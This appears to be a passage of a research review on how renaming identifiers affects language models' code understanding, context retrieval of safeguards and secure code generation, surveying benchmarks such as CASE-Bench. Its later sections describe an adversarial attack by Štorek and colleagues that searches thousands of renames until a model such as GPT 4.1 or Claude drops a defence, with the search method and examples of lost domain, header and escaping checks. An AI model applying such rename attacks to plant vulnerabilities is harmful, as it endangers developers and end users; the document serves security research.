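Misleading names did the most harm to every model. Placeholders such as `var0` lowered scores by at most about four points and slightly helped DeepSeek-Coder-V2. This suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the whole problem, because otherwise a placeholder should do about as much harm as an ordinary word from another program. The results for similar names are harder to explain by what the names suggest to a model, since a near-synonym should then do less harm than a placeholder, and it did more. Shen and colleagues suspect that near-synonyms bring associations of their own, but they didn't test this.

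The way errors follow misleading names is stronger evidence of the names' influence than the number of errors. In one example, the supplied code began to calculate how far the numbers in a list lie from their average. When the code used names borrowed from a function about even and odd numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo continued it by counting the even and odd numbers in the list. In another experiment, models chose between a correct description of a program and a description of the program its misleading names came from. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names and with placeholders, but only 76% with misleading names.

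*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) found a different ranking of harmful names when models had to predict the output of 96 solutions to programming-contest problems. Names made of characters that look alike lowered accuracy most for all four models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83% to 69% with these names, but only to 82% with names that described the wrong behaviour. On this task, brittleness looks like the better explanation.

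The difference between the tasks may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A model can in principle work out a program's output from the code alone, but to write the rest of a function, it has to infer what the author wanted, and names are some of the best evidence for that. A control experiment by Shen and colleagues supports this: when the surrounding operations already determined a variable's type, renaming it changed the models' accuracy by about three points at most.

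Whether a new function needs a second login step depends on what the author wanted. If this account is right, suggestive names should influence `change_recovery_email`, where the request doesn't mention that step, more than a task whose answer is already in the code.

### What a model would lose by ignoring names

Suppose the constructed application has two functions, one that starts by returning early unless `newsletter_opt_in` is true and another that does the same for `mfa_passed`. Apart from the names, the two conditions have the same structure. The model can tell from the names which condition to copy into a function that changes a customer's recovery address. If it ignored them, it would have to find the answer elsewhere in the code or guess.

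Le and colleagues describe code as having two channels: structure, which determines what the program does, and names, which convey what it is for. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original code. After the researchers replaced the names, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned a game. Across a set of similar programs, its score for explaining their overall purpose fell from 87 to 59 out of 100, as judged by GPT-4o itself. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) notes that expert programmers also use names as "beacons" to form an early idea of what code does.

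Training a model to depend less on names can make it worse at handling ordinary code. When Shen and colleagues trained a small model, CodeT5, on code with placeholder names, it got better at summarising misleadingly named code but worse at summarising ordinary code. Most code that developers give an assistant has reasonably accurate names, so using them usually helps.

### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

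The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether models that reason before answering, and so can trace what a variable does, depend less on its name. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced all the identifiers in short Python programs with common names from unrelated projects and asked models to predict the output.

| Model | Original names | Replaced names |
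|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% |

Renaming variables hurt GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, far more than GPT-5 Nano, a small, cheap model. The researchers used the default settings, which may explain the difference. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 doesn't reason unless the developer turns reasoning on. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* lists medium effort as the default for models before GPT-5.1, including GPT-5 Nano. So GPT-5 Nano was probably reasoning while GPT-5.2 wasn't. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that compressing GPT-5 Nano made it more robust. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

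GPT-5.2's 99% may also overstate how well it understood the original programs. Its accuracy fell to 80% when the researchers kept the names and changed only the inputs, and to 76% when they kept the programs and inputs but added instructions about types and errors. These drops are hard to explain if the model was working through the code. It may have recognised many of the problems, which come from a public benchmark, and any change could have interfered with that recognition. Le and colleagues found signs of such recognition in GPT-4o. Given contest programs with new inputs, it returned the old published answer 13 times with the original names, five times with unreadable names and twice with misleading ones.

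Smaller open models allow a more direct comparison. Llama 3.1 8B predicted 38% of outputs correctly, and a version trained to reason predicted 66%. Replacing the names lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for the ordinary version and 4.9 for the reasoning version. Reasoning did not make this model less sensitive to names, even though it greatly improved accuracy.

*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) reports that models trained to reason are more accurate on obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read, but that very long reasoning brings diminishing returns. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) found shortcuts based on surface wording in 10.7% of reasoning traces for obfuscated code, compared with 6.3% for the original code.

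These comparisons measure how well models understand existing programs, not whether they add a security check to new ones, and the models tested are less advanced than those of late 2026. Reasoning could plausibly help with the renamed `can_export`, because the line `flag = session.code_ok` is still there. A model with that line in its context could trace the value and work out that `flag` records a successful code check.

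## How surrounding code and its names decide whether the model sees a safeguard

A model can trace `flag` back to `session.code_ok` only if the line connecting them is in its context. In a large project, the assistant sends the model only a small part of the code, and most ways of choosing that part rely on names. A rename can therefore also lead to a missing security check because the model never receives the code that would have prompted it to write the check.

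Suppose the constructed application keeps its second-factor rule in a file called `guards.py`:

```python
def require_mfa(session):
    mfa_passed = session.code_ok
    if not mfa_passed: raise CodeNeeded()
```

Functions that make sensitive changes call `require_mfa` first. A colleague renames `require_mfa` to `require_flag` and `mfa_passed` to `flag` throughout the project, without changing the program's behaviour. Later, a developer starts writing `change_recovery_email` in another file. Whether the assistant finds the renamed guard depends on how it searches.

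### Searching by words

BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s, is still a standard way to search by words. The search tool splits the project into chunks, takes a query (often the code just before the cursor) and scores each chunk by the words it shares with the query:

`score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))`

The sum covers every word *t* in the query. The number of times the word appears in the chunk is *f*, and *L* is the chunk's length divided by the average length. The settings *k* and *b*, often 1.2 and 0.75, limit the reward for repeating a word and reduce the advantage of long chunks. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight:

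`IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))`

Here *N* is the number of chunks and *n* is the number that contain the word.

In this example, a project has 1,000 chunks, each of average length, and a tool splits names at underscores. For simplicity, the example counts only three of the query's words: `change`, which appears in 50 chunks; `session`, in 200; and `mfa`, in 5. Their IDF values are 2.99, 1.61 and 5.20. The guard contains `mfa` three times and `session` twice, so it scores 5.20 × 1.57 + 1.61 × 1.375, or about 10.4. A function that changes a customer's display name, and needs no second factor, contains `change` once and `session` twice, so it scores 5.2.

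The table shows what happens to the two scores after the rename.

| Source of the third query word | Word in the guard | Guard | Display-name function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, before the rename | `mfa` | 10.4 | 5.2 |
| The developer's sentence, which still says "MFA" | `flag` | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Code that the rename also changed | `flag`, found in 200 chunks | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Code that the rename also changed | A rare word, found in 5 chunks | 10.4 | 5.2 |

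The rename breaks the match if the query comes from the developer's own words. A query taken from code that the rename also changed still matches, but a common word counts for much less than a rare one, so the guard can rank below a function with no second-factor check even though the colleague renamed everything consistently.

BM25 may also fail to retrieve a guard that nobody has renamed. *SpecAgent* (2025) describes a case from the plotting library seaborn in which the correct code had to call a helper function elsewhere in the project. The helper shared too few words with the new function's description and signature, so BM25 didn't retrieve it and the model didn't call it.

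### Searching by meaning

Embedding search can match a query to code by meaning, even when they share no words. A model converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and chunks with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The tool then finds the chunks whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A query such as "confirm the second login step" could in principle find the guard whatever its name.

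In practice, names affect these embeddings a great deal. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested search on C and C++ functions from real GitHub projects, with queries that described what each function did without using its names. The researchers replaced every identifier in the code, first with placeholders such as `func_a` and then with random names. This table shows how often the right function came first before and after renaming, for functions that use data types defined by their own project.

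| Embedding model | Original names | Placeholders | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-code-3 | 86% | 68% | 57% |
| Nomic-emb-code | 86% | 55% | 35% |
| OASIS | 81% | 57% | 47% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-large | 72% | 25% | 19% |
| CodeT5+ | 36% | 11% | 7% |

After renaming, functions that used only the standard library were easier to find than those in the table. Voyage-code-3's score on them fell from 81% to 76% with placeholders and to 73% with random names. `require_mfa` is more like the functions in the table because it works on the application's own session object. Training two of the models further on renamed code didn't close the gap. However, *Deep Code Search with Naming-Agnostic Contrastive Multi-View Learning* (2024) describes a search model built to ignore variable names, and its results didn't change when the names did.

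Renaming one variable is a much smaller edit than replacing every name. *CreativeBench* (2026) found that renaming a single variable moved a program's embedding by 0.0008, or 0.04% of the possible range. Adding a short comment moved it about nine times as far. A shift as small as the one from the rename could reorder search results only when two chunks were almost tied. Renaming the guard, its variable and every call to it would have a larger effect, but probably a much smaller one than the changes in *CLARC*.

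An assistant that searches with the code around the cursor should be less exposed to a rename than one that searches with the developer's written request. Venuta, Tosoni and Ferragina (2026), in *Candidate Recall in Large-Scale Code-to-Code Retrieval*, used code instead of descriptions as queries. One of their tests covered pairs of Java functions that differ only in layout, comments, names and fixed values. All 23 versions of the embedding models scored 98%. The identical scores suggest that the test was easy, but they show that embeddings can match renamed copies.

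### Following calls and searching for exact text

A call graph records which functions call which others. A parser builds it from the code, and a search tool can follow its links between files. If a colleague renames the guard and all its callers together, every link stays in place. Graphs can also help models. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) reports that, in a code summarisation test, random names lowered a text-only model's score by 15.2% and the score of a model that also received a graph by 0.3%.

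A graph tool can't follow a link directly from the unfinished `change_recovery_email` to the guard, because the function doesn't call the guard yet. The tool has to go through a neighbour, such as a `change_password` function in the same file that already calls the guard. Some graph tools also rely on names in their first step. *Better Call Grep* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GraphCoder first shortlists chunks by the words they share with the query, and uses the structure of the code only to rank that shortlist.

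Coding agents often use grep, a program that finds exact text. In *Better Call Grep*, models wrote their own search commands to find code that would help them complete an unfinished line. In a sample of 381 commands, 41% looked for a method name, 36% for a class name and 18% for a variable name. With one model, these searches led to exactly the right Python completion in 39% of cases, against 25% for BM25.

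An agent that has read `require_flag` in a calling function can find the guard by searching for that name as easily as before, but one that guesses `mfa` will get no results and may reasonably conclude that the project has no such rule. Common names cause a different problem. In *Better Call Grep*, searches for words such as `init`, `config` and `run` returned so many irrelevant matches that the useful code often dropped out of the final selection.

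Agents can switch to another kind of search when one fails, and *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) found that small agents located the right files more reliably when they searched by meaning than when they matched words. But several kinds of search tool do badly when a query contains no names from the code. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, wrote 25 queries that described only the code's structure, such as functions with more than 15 parameters. Embedding search, fixed search pipelines and agents that explore a code graph all performed far worse on these queries than on ordinary bug reports, which tend to mention the relevant names.

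Researchers have measured how renaming affects search, but for the second-factor guard all of this remains an inference.

### The same task with different context

A failed search matters only if the retrieved code affects the security of what the model writes. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this with CASE-Bench, a set of 145 tasks based on 144 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they took the project as it stood just before the fix and removed the vulnerable region, which had a median length of ten lines. A model then had to write the missing code from a description that said what the code should do but didn't mention any attack.

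Every task has functional tests and a working exploit. The researchers confirmed that the original and repaired code both passed the tests, and that the exploit worked only on the original. They also confirmed that code which refuses every request fails the tests, so a model couldn't score as secure by blocking everyone. The generated code could have any of the four outcomes from the login example, including correct but exploitable.

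One task comes from libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. Its GIF reader didn't check whether an image had a width of zero, which led to a division by zero. The readers for other image formats in the same project did check. Four search methods failed to find any of those checks, and each time GPT-5.4 used their context, it wrote a GIF reader that worked but could crash on a zero-width image. A fifth method retrieved the reader for Targa images, which contains the check. GPT-5.4 copied the check, and its code was secure in every run.

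Six models attempted each task three times under each of 19 conditions, for a total of 49,590 generations. Thirteen of the conditions were methods for choosing context, of which eleven aimed at working code and two at security. The other six were controls. The table gives a selection, with the share of all generations in each column.

| Context added to the target file | Works | Works and is secure | Correct but exploitable |
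|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| BM25 search | 60.3% | 11.5% | 48.8% |
| Several search tools, chosen for each task (ProCC-Multi) | 65.1% | 14.9% | 50.2% |
| Code selected by the agent Claude Code | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% |
| As much of the repository as fits, about 118,000 tokens | 60.9% | 12.1% | 48.8% |
| Safeguards and attack path marked by experts | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% |

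The eleven methods aimed at producing working code raised the functional pass rate by up to 8.2 percentage points, but the secure pass rate by at most 3.7. None of their effects on security was statistically significant, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more, so smaller benefits may be real. With ProCC-Multi, which produced the most working code, 72% of the gain was code that was correct but exploitable.

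For the last row, experts who knew the vulnerability selected the context. No assistant could be expected to match their selection, but all of it was available in the projects the other methods had searched. Yu and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for the difference. The search methods build their queries from what the new code does, so they may find unprotected functions that do a similar job and miss the safeguard, which often sits in a central file that looks nothing like the new code.

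The secure pass rates are low partly because every task uses a place in code where human programmers had already made a mistake. These rates aren't estimates of how often assistants write secure code in general.

### Access rules are the hardest to find

The 25 access-control tasks are the closest to the second-factor example because almost all of them depend on a rule specific to the project, such as which permission a company requires for a page. A model can't work out such a rule from general knowledge of secure programming. The models wrote secure code in 2.0% of attempts with the target file alone, 2.9% with the context selected by Claude Code, and 17.6% with the context marked by experts.

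Yu and colleagues describe one of these tasks, which involved OpenEMR, a medical records system. On one of its pages, any logged-in user could amend a patient's record. The required permission appeared only in a different file, and similar pages had no check. Each condition produced 18 versions of the missing code. With the target file alone, none was secure. With the ordinary search methods, at most three were secure, because these methods tended to retrieve the similar pages without a check. With the experts' context, 12 were secure, and another four checked the permission too late, after the program had processed the request.

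A function that changes a recovery address would be in much the same position if the functions most similar to it needed no second factor. The OpenEMR result also shows that retrieval alone isn't enough, because the model still has to put the check in the right place.

### Removing a safeguard or adding a bad example

Search methods differ in many ways at once, so comparing whole methods leaves some doubt about the cause. Yu and colleagues therefore started from the same context each time and changed one element, using three of the models.

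Removing a safeguard from the experts' context lowered the secure pass rate by 3.9 to 8.1 points, depending on the kind of safeguard. On access-control tasks, removing the code containing the access rule lowered it by 11.3 points. The drops were nearly the same when the researchers replaced the removed code with irrelevant code of the same length, so the missing content caused them, not a shorter prompt. Of the results that no longer passed, 56% to 62% still worked but were exploitable. The others stopped working, which means some safeguards also helped the models write functional code.

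For 74 tasks, the project contained at least one example of code that handled the same kind of untrusted input without a check. Adding one such example to the context raised the share of correct but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even though the safeguard was still there. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points.

*SoK* (2025) seems to contradict this, but its results and those of CASE-Bench are both compatible with a small tendency to imitate insecure code. In the *SoK* experiment, six models saw either a vulnerable function or its repaired version and then wrote their own code. Seeing the vulnerable version increased vulnerabilities by 1.0% to 5.5%, which wasn't statistically significant, and the paper concludes that models don't learn vulnerabilities from context. But the experiment used 200 functions, too few to detect an effect of five points reliably.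 Its highest estimate is close to the 6.3 points in CASE-Bench, though its lowest is far below.

Search tools do little to keep insecure examples out. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 of them on pairs of functions with the same purpose, one secure and one vulnerable. On one of the two security datasets, the best tool ranked the secure version higher 58% of the time and BM25 did so 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result on the other dataset was 70%. If a rename pushes the guard down the ranking, an unprotected function can move up despite being insecure.

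Sending more code doesn't solve this. With one of the search methods in CASE-Bench, the secure pass rate reached 16.6% at 8,000 tokens of context but fell to 14.6% at 32,000, where 90% of the contexts included an insecure example. Longer contexts also make a safeguard easier to overlook. Placing it in the middle instead of in the best position lowered the score by 0.6 points at 4,000 tokens and by 5.9 points at 64,000.

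### Renaming a safeguard the model can already see

CASE-Bench tests renaming directly. Yu and colleagues gave the safeguard a neutral name throughout the repository and left it in the context. The secure pass rate fell by 3.1 points overall, by 4.6 on web tasks and by 1.2 on memory-safety tasks. They conclude that models partly recognise safeguards by names such as `check_permission`.

This is stronger evidence for the second-factor example than removing or adding code, because a rename leaves the safeguard's logic in place, but it is still modest. The overall effect is barely above three points, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference that matters in practice, and they treat the test as exploratory. They didn't rename an unrelated function for comparison, so brittleness could account for part of the drop. Their results also aren't specific to second-factor checks.

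The test also doesn't show whether a rename can keep a search from finding the safeguard, because the model received the safeguard under either name. A rename that also hid the safeguard from the search could do more damage, perhaps closer to the effect of removing it, but whether this would happen often is unknown.

Another CASE-Bench result suggests that most harmless edits have little effect. The researchers made variants of 40 tasks with the same behaviour to check whether models had memorised the originals, and the secure pass rate differed by at most 1.6 points. Opposite changes in different tasks could cancel out in that average. The small difference is also consistent with the renaming result if the safeguard's name matters more than the names around it.

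### What coding agents look at

In CASE-Bench, coding agents usually missed the relevant safeguard, even though they could keep searching for it. Yu and colleagues tested Claude Code with one model and SWE-agent with two. The agents saw 16 to 26 times as much code as ordinary search methods supplied, but found the safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. When the project contained an insecure example, they saw that example in 43% to 51% of runs. Compared with the best search method for the same model, the agents produced working code more often, by 2.7 to 7.1 points, but the security of their code differed by −1.3 to +0.5 points.

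Their search terms help to explain this, since about 71% named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. Few of these agents would have searched for `mfa`, so replacing that word would have spoiled few searches. The name might matter more when an agent skims a list of matches and decides which to open, a step CASE-Bench didn't test. An agent could recognize a login rule from `require_mfa` but not from `require_flag`.

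Agents that saw the safeguard and used it wrote secure code in 34.5% of runs, compared with 12.7% for those that never saw it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the edits to fixed contexts, because easier tasks may lead agents both to find the safeguard and to write secure code. Agents that saw the safeguard didn't use it in 41% of runs, and only 15.8% of those runs ended in secure code.

Edits that don't change what code does can also disrupt an agent's search. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had agents fix bugs in projects before and after random edits of this kind, including renaming local variables to synonyms. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, with a statistically significant drop in 6 of the 16 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. In one run, unused strings containing a word from the bug report filled the search results and led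 the agent away from the relevant code. In another, the agent noticed that the code looked odd, found the rewrite in the version history and reversed it before fixing the bug. The experiment didn't test security, and because it mixed renames with 13 other kinds of edit, it can't show how much of the disruption came from names.

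## The first attack experiments: eight models and GitHub Copilot

An attacker with access to the same model as the victim can try thousands of variable names in private and commit only one that works. Štorek and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such names and ran it against eight language models. They also experimented with GitHub Copilot and found a rename that made it write an exploitable database query.

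### How the search works

The program, Greedy Cayley Graph Search, starts from a single prompt containing a function for the model to write and some existing code as context. Each basic move replaces every occurrence of one name in the context with another. A Cayley graph is a mathematical map of everything that a set of basic moves can produce in combination. Here the map is an infinite tree in which each branch adds another rename, so the program can visit only a tiny part of it.

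It begins with a random batch of single renames. For each one, it changes the context, has the model write the function and runs the tests on the result. If the code fails in the way the attacker wants, the search ends. Otherwise, the program records how confident the model was in the code it just wrote:

`confidence = (1 / |y|) × Σ log p(y_t | context, y_<t)`

Here *y* is the generated code and |*y*| is its length in tokens. The sum adds the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. Dividing by the length stops long functions from scoring lower just because they are long, so the measure is called the length-normalised log-likelihood. The score is never above zero. A model that gives each token a probability of 90% scores −0.105, and one that gives each token 80% scores −0.223.

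If no single rename works, the program combines them, starting with those that left the model least confident. Suppose the model scores −0.10 with the original names, −0.18 after rename A and −0.12 after rename B. The program applies A, adds B and tests the pair. It then adds the rename with the next-lowest score, skipping any that conflict with earlier ones. After going through the whole batch, it draws another. It stops at the first success or when it reaches its query limit.

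The confidence scores require the model's token probabilities. OpenAI provided these for GPT 4.1, but Anthropic didn't for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, so the researchers could only try random single renames on Claude. They also ran this random search on the six open models to see how much the confidence scores helped.

### Lower confidence is a tendency

Combining renames makes sense if their effects accumulate, a property the researchers call monotonicity. If renames *g* and *h* each lower the model's confidence, applying both should lower it at least as much as the stronger one does alone.

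`confidence(g and h) ≤ min(confidence(g), confidence(h))`

The researchers tested the inequality by sampling pairs of renames that each lowered confidence and comparing its two sides. A one-tailed t-test, which is a test of whether an average difference lies in the predicted direction, gave p-values below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the open models on two sets of ordinary programming problems. If combining renames made no difference on average, a result that strong would occur less than twice in ten billion tests.

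This is good evidence of a tendency, but the inequality can still fail for many individual pairs, because with enough data a t-test can detect an average effect far too small to predict the next case. For example, if the second rename lowered the confidence score by an average of 0.01 across 10,000 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the p-value would be around 10⁻²³, even smaller than the study's. Yet if the differences followed a bell curve, the score would rise in about 46% of the pairs.

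The confidence score also doesn't measure whether the code is secure. The constructed `log_in` function is about 70 tokens long. If a rename cut the probability of the decisive `if` from 77% to 55% and changed nothing else, the score would drop by only 0.005, because the formula averages that choice with all the others. A rename that made the model slightly less sure of every token could lower the score much more without making the model likelier to omit the check.

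That may be why the scores helped so little on security tasks. For the six open models, guided search changed the attack success rate by between −2.7 and +6.7 percentage points compared with random single renames, and results often varied by that much from run to run. Every successful security attack on GPT 4.1 used a single rename, so combining renames did not help.

The scores appear to be more useful when they measure the model's confidence in the decision itself. Štorek and colleagues also attacked three small models trained to predict whether a C function contains a defect. Here the program tracked the probability of the correct verdict. It reversed between 93% and 98% of the correct verdicts, depending on the model, while the best of four older attack methods reversed between 74% and 87%. Retraining the small models on attacked examples didn't stop it. But the models' verdicts were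 not very dependable even before the attack, since they were only about 62% accurate on a yes-or-no question.

### The test prompts

For the main experiment, the researchers built prompts like those of a generic coding assistant. Each contained one problem to solve and three solved problems, chosen at random from the same collection, to stand in for the rest of a project. The program changed names in the solved problems, and the model had to write the new function.

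The instructions told the model to follow the naming conventions and style of the supplied functions, to reuse those functions where possible and to watch for global variables. The researchers also wrote the opening of the model's answer, in which the model appears to confirm that it has done all this. A real assistant's instructions may put less emphasis on imitation, in which case a strange name in the context might matter less.

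The problems came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain 164 and 378 short Python problems with functional tests, and from the Python part of CWEval, the security task set that Sternfeld and colleagues also used. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and counted an attack only if the model had solved the problem with the original names. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, an attack succeeded if the new code failed any test. On CWEval, the new code had to be correct but exploitable.

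Every counted task started with a correct answer, so the renames could only make the results worse. Sternfeld and colleagues had found that meaningless edits sometimes add a missing check, but this design excludes such cases.

### Results

Across all models and both kinds of search, the attack success rate averaged 83.67% for bugs and 52.26% for vulnerabilities. The table shows the results for the two commercial models and for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, the most resistant open model.

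| Model | Search | Bugs, HumanEval+ | Bugs, MBPP+ | Vulnerabilities, CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | Guided | 82% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Unguided | 92% | 98% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Guided | 51% | 75% | 28% |

Newer releases have replaced all three models. The tested version of Claude dates from October 2024 and GPT 4.1 from April 2025, so the percentages are for models that were already old when the paper appeared at a conference in July 2026.

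The averages include each open model twice, once for each kind of search, and each commercial model once. Counting each model once, with its better result, would change the vulnerability figure only slightly, to about 52.8%. The conference paper's abstract instead gives a headline figure of 73.20%, which combines bugs and vulnerabilities. The first version by Štorek and colleagues gives 75.72%, which also includes the small models that classify code.

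The experiments counted a wide range of faults as bugs. In one example, Claude wrote a function for the derivative of a polynomial, and after a rename it returned a list containing zero when the polynomial was a constant. Zero is the correct derivative, but the benchmark required the answer in another form. Many of the other bugs also appeared only on unusual inputs. For 49% of the HumanEval+ problems, at least one of the eight models produced faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests. A developer with fewer tests could easily miss such faults.

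GPT 4.1 was much harder to attack on MBPP+ than on HumanEval+, and the researchers couldn't find out why because they had no access to the model's workings.

### Only 25 security tasks

The vulnerability rates come from very few tasks, so they are less precise than they look. ARISE Lab's project page for the benchmark, *CWEval-bench*, lists 25 Python tasks. Each model's score before the attack shows how many of those tasks it solved securely, and therefore how many the researchers could try to break.

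| Model | Solved before the attack | Attack succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 | 12 of 25 | 6 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 10 of 25 | 4 | 40% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 9 of 25 | 6 on average | 67% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 13 of 25 | 3.6 on average | 28% |

The success counts for the two commercial models, six for GPT 4.1 and four for Claude, are reconstructed from the percentages, but another result supports them. In successful attacks, the changed name appeared in an average of 1.17 places for GPT 4.1 and 1.75 for Claude, which is consistent with seven places across six successes and seven across four. These figures also imply that five of the six successful attacks on GPT 4.1 changed a name that appeared only once in the context.

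The highest vulnerability rate at temperature 0, 66.67%, can mean six tasks out of nine. If the tasks were a random sample of similar ones, GPT 4.1's six out of 12 would be compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 79%. The sample is too small for a meaningful comparison between GPT 4.1 and Claude, and the researchers also attacked them with different searches. The study provides solid evidence that renames leading to vulnerable code exist for several independently developed models. Across all eight models, the attacks produced 17 different types of weakness.

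The models also failed many of these tasks without an attack. With the original names, GPT 4.1 failed to produce working, secure code for 13 of the 25 tasks, more than twice as many as the search later broke.

### How rare the harmful renames were

An attack success rate of 50% means that the program found at least one harmful rename for half of the tasks before it stopped searching, not that half of all renames are dangerous. On the security tasks, it needed an average of roughly 2,900 to 5,900 queries per attack, depending on the model and the kind of search. For bugs, it needed between 20 and 501 queries.

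The unguided searches allow a rough estimate of how often a random rename did harm. Each query tested one random rename, and the search stopped at the first success, so the harmful share is about the success rate divided by the average number of queries:

`0.40 / 4,690 ≈ 0.000085`

For Claude, that is about one rename in 11,700. It is about one in 4,700 for DeepSeek Coder 33B and one in 25,700 for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, with the other open models in between. Renames that caused a bug were far more common, from about one in 22 to one in 1,150. These figures assume that the average number of queries includes failed searches. If it doesn't, harmful renames were even rarer.

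These figures are also averages across tasks, some of which probably had many harmful renames and others none. The new names were drawn at random from a large public collection of Python code, whereas a developer tidying up a file would choose a name that fits. And a renamed variable stays in the project, where it may end up in hundreds of prompts, so the chance of harm in one prompt isn't the total risk from one rename.

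Still, the estimate helps to distinguish ordinary renaming from a deliberate attack. A colleague who renames a variable for clarity picks one name from a very large number of possibilities, and probably a better one than a random choice would give. But a patient attacker can try thousands of names. The time needed is no great obstacle, since the researchers' final runs against each commercial model took about a day and a half for all three collections of problems.

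The researchers describe their results at temperature 0 as a lower bound, because the attack appeared to get easier at higher temperatures. With guided search at a temperature of 1, the success rate for vulnerabilities in Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B rose from 28% to 83%, and the average number of queries fell from 5,839 to 1,456. But at that temperature, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In the constructed login example, 23% of attempts at a temperature of 1 left out the check even with the original names. A search that stops at the first insecure answer would soon find one in that example, whatever it renamed. To separate the effect of renaming from the effect of repeated attempts, the researchers would need a control that sent the unchanged prompt just as many times.

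This problem also affects Claude's results, but less severely. Anthropic doesn't guarantee identical answers at temperature 0, so some of the failures over thousands of queries may have been due to chance.

### Three defences that disappeared

Štorek and colleagues show the code from three of the successful attacks. In each, changing one name led the model to drop or weaken a defence, but the function still worked.

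The first involves redirects, where a website sends the user's browser on to another address. GPT 4.1 had to write a function that accepts an address only if it belongs to a given domain. This is the central condition before and after the rename, slightly simplified:

```python
# Original names in the context
if host == domain or host.endswith("." + domain):

# One parameter renamed
if host.endswith(domain):
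```

Both versions accept `music.example.com` for the domain `example.com`, and both reject `another.com`. The second also accepts `attackerswebsiteexample.com`, because it lacks the comparison that includes the dot before the domain. An attacker could register that address and use the trusted site's redirect to send people there. All four examples in the task's description give the same result with either version, so a security test would have to try a lookalike address to find the flaw.

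The program renamed the parameter `results` to `adapter_mode` in a function that saves text to a temporary file. Neither name is related to web addresses. The program didn't update the function's written description, which still referred to `results`. The code ran as before, but a careful reviewer could have questioned the mismatch.

In the second case, GPT 4.1 had to write code that stores information from a user's request in an HTTP header, one of the lines of settings that a server sends along with a web page. A line break marks the end of a header, so if an attacker can include one in the stored text, whatever follows it can become a new header or part of the page. With the original names, GPT 4.1 wrote checks for the kind of header, the type of the content, the type of the header collection, and line breaks, and labelled each of the four as defensive in a comment. After the rename, it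 wrote only the check on the kind of header.

The renamed function writes a welcome message, and its new name was an unrelated phrase about configuration. After the change, the function still made user input safe before putting it on a web page, so the model's context still contained an example of defensive code.

The task in the third case was the same welcome message, in which Claude had to insert a username for display on a web page. With the original names, Claude escaped the username, converting characters such as angle brackets so that the browser would show them as text instead of treating them as code. It also added a greeting for users with no name. This time the program renamed a function that builds a web address for looking up a user, again using an unrelated phrase. After the rename, Claude wrote a single line that inserted the username unchanged, so an attacker could choose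 a username containing a script and the browser would run it.

None of the new names has an evident link to the fault that followed. They don't imply that input is already safe or that checks are unnecessary, so the faults look more like a sign that the models are brittle than a response to what the names mean. This is to be expected when a program tries thousands of unrelated names and keeps whichever one works.

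The rename may still have influenced the model in a vaguer way. A function with a nonsensical name may look like careless work, and the prompt told the model to match the style of the surrounding code. Two of the three functions became noticeably plainer after the rename, with fewer comments and fewer precautions of any sort. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

### The same tasks with newer models

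Some defences are much easier to make a model leave out than others, because models seldom write them anyway. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran 32 models on all 119 CWEval tasks in five languages, including Python, without renaming anything. They drew 100 answers per task, which gives a far better estimate of a model's usual behaviour than the single answer at temperature 0.

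Most of the 32 models left out the line-break check in nearly all of their working answers. They checked the kind of header and then stored the value unchanged, as GPT 4.1 did after the rename. OpenAI's models were the exception. GPT-5 wrote secure code in more than half of its working answers to this type of task, but the newer GPT-5.6 models lost part of that gain. GPT 4.1 wasn't among the 32, but its original, secure answer was probably unusual and scored only slightly higher than the insecure alternative, so a small shift in the scores would be enough to remove the check.

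HTML escaping has improved more. None of the working answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship of July 2026, had this weakness. A rename would presumably have to shift the scores much further to make that model leave out the escaping, though neither study tested this.

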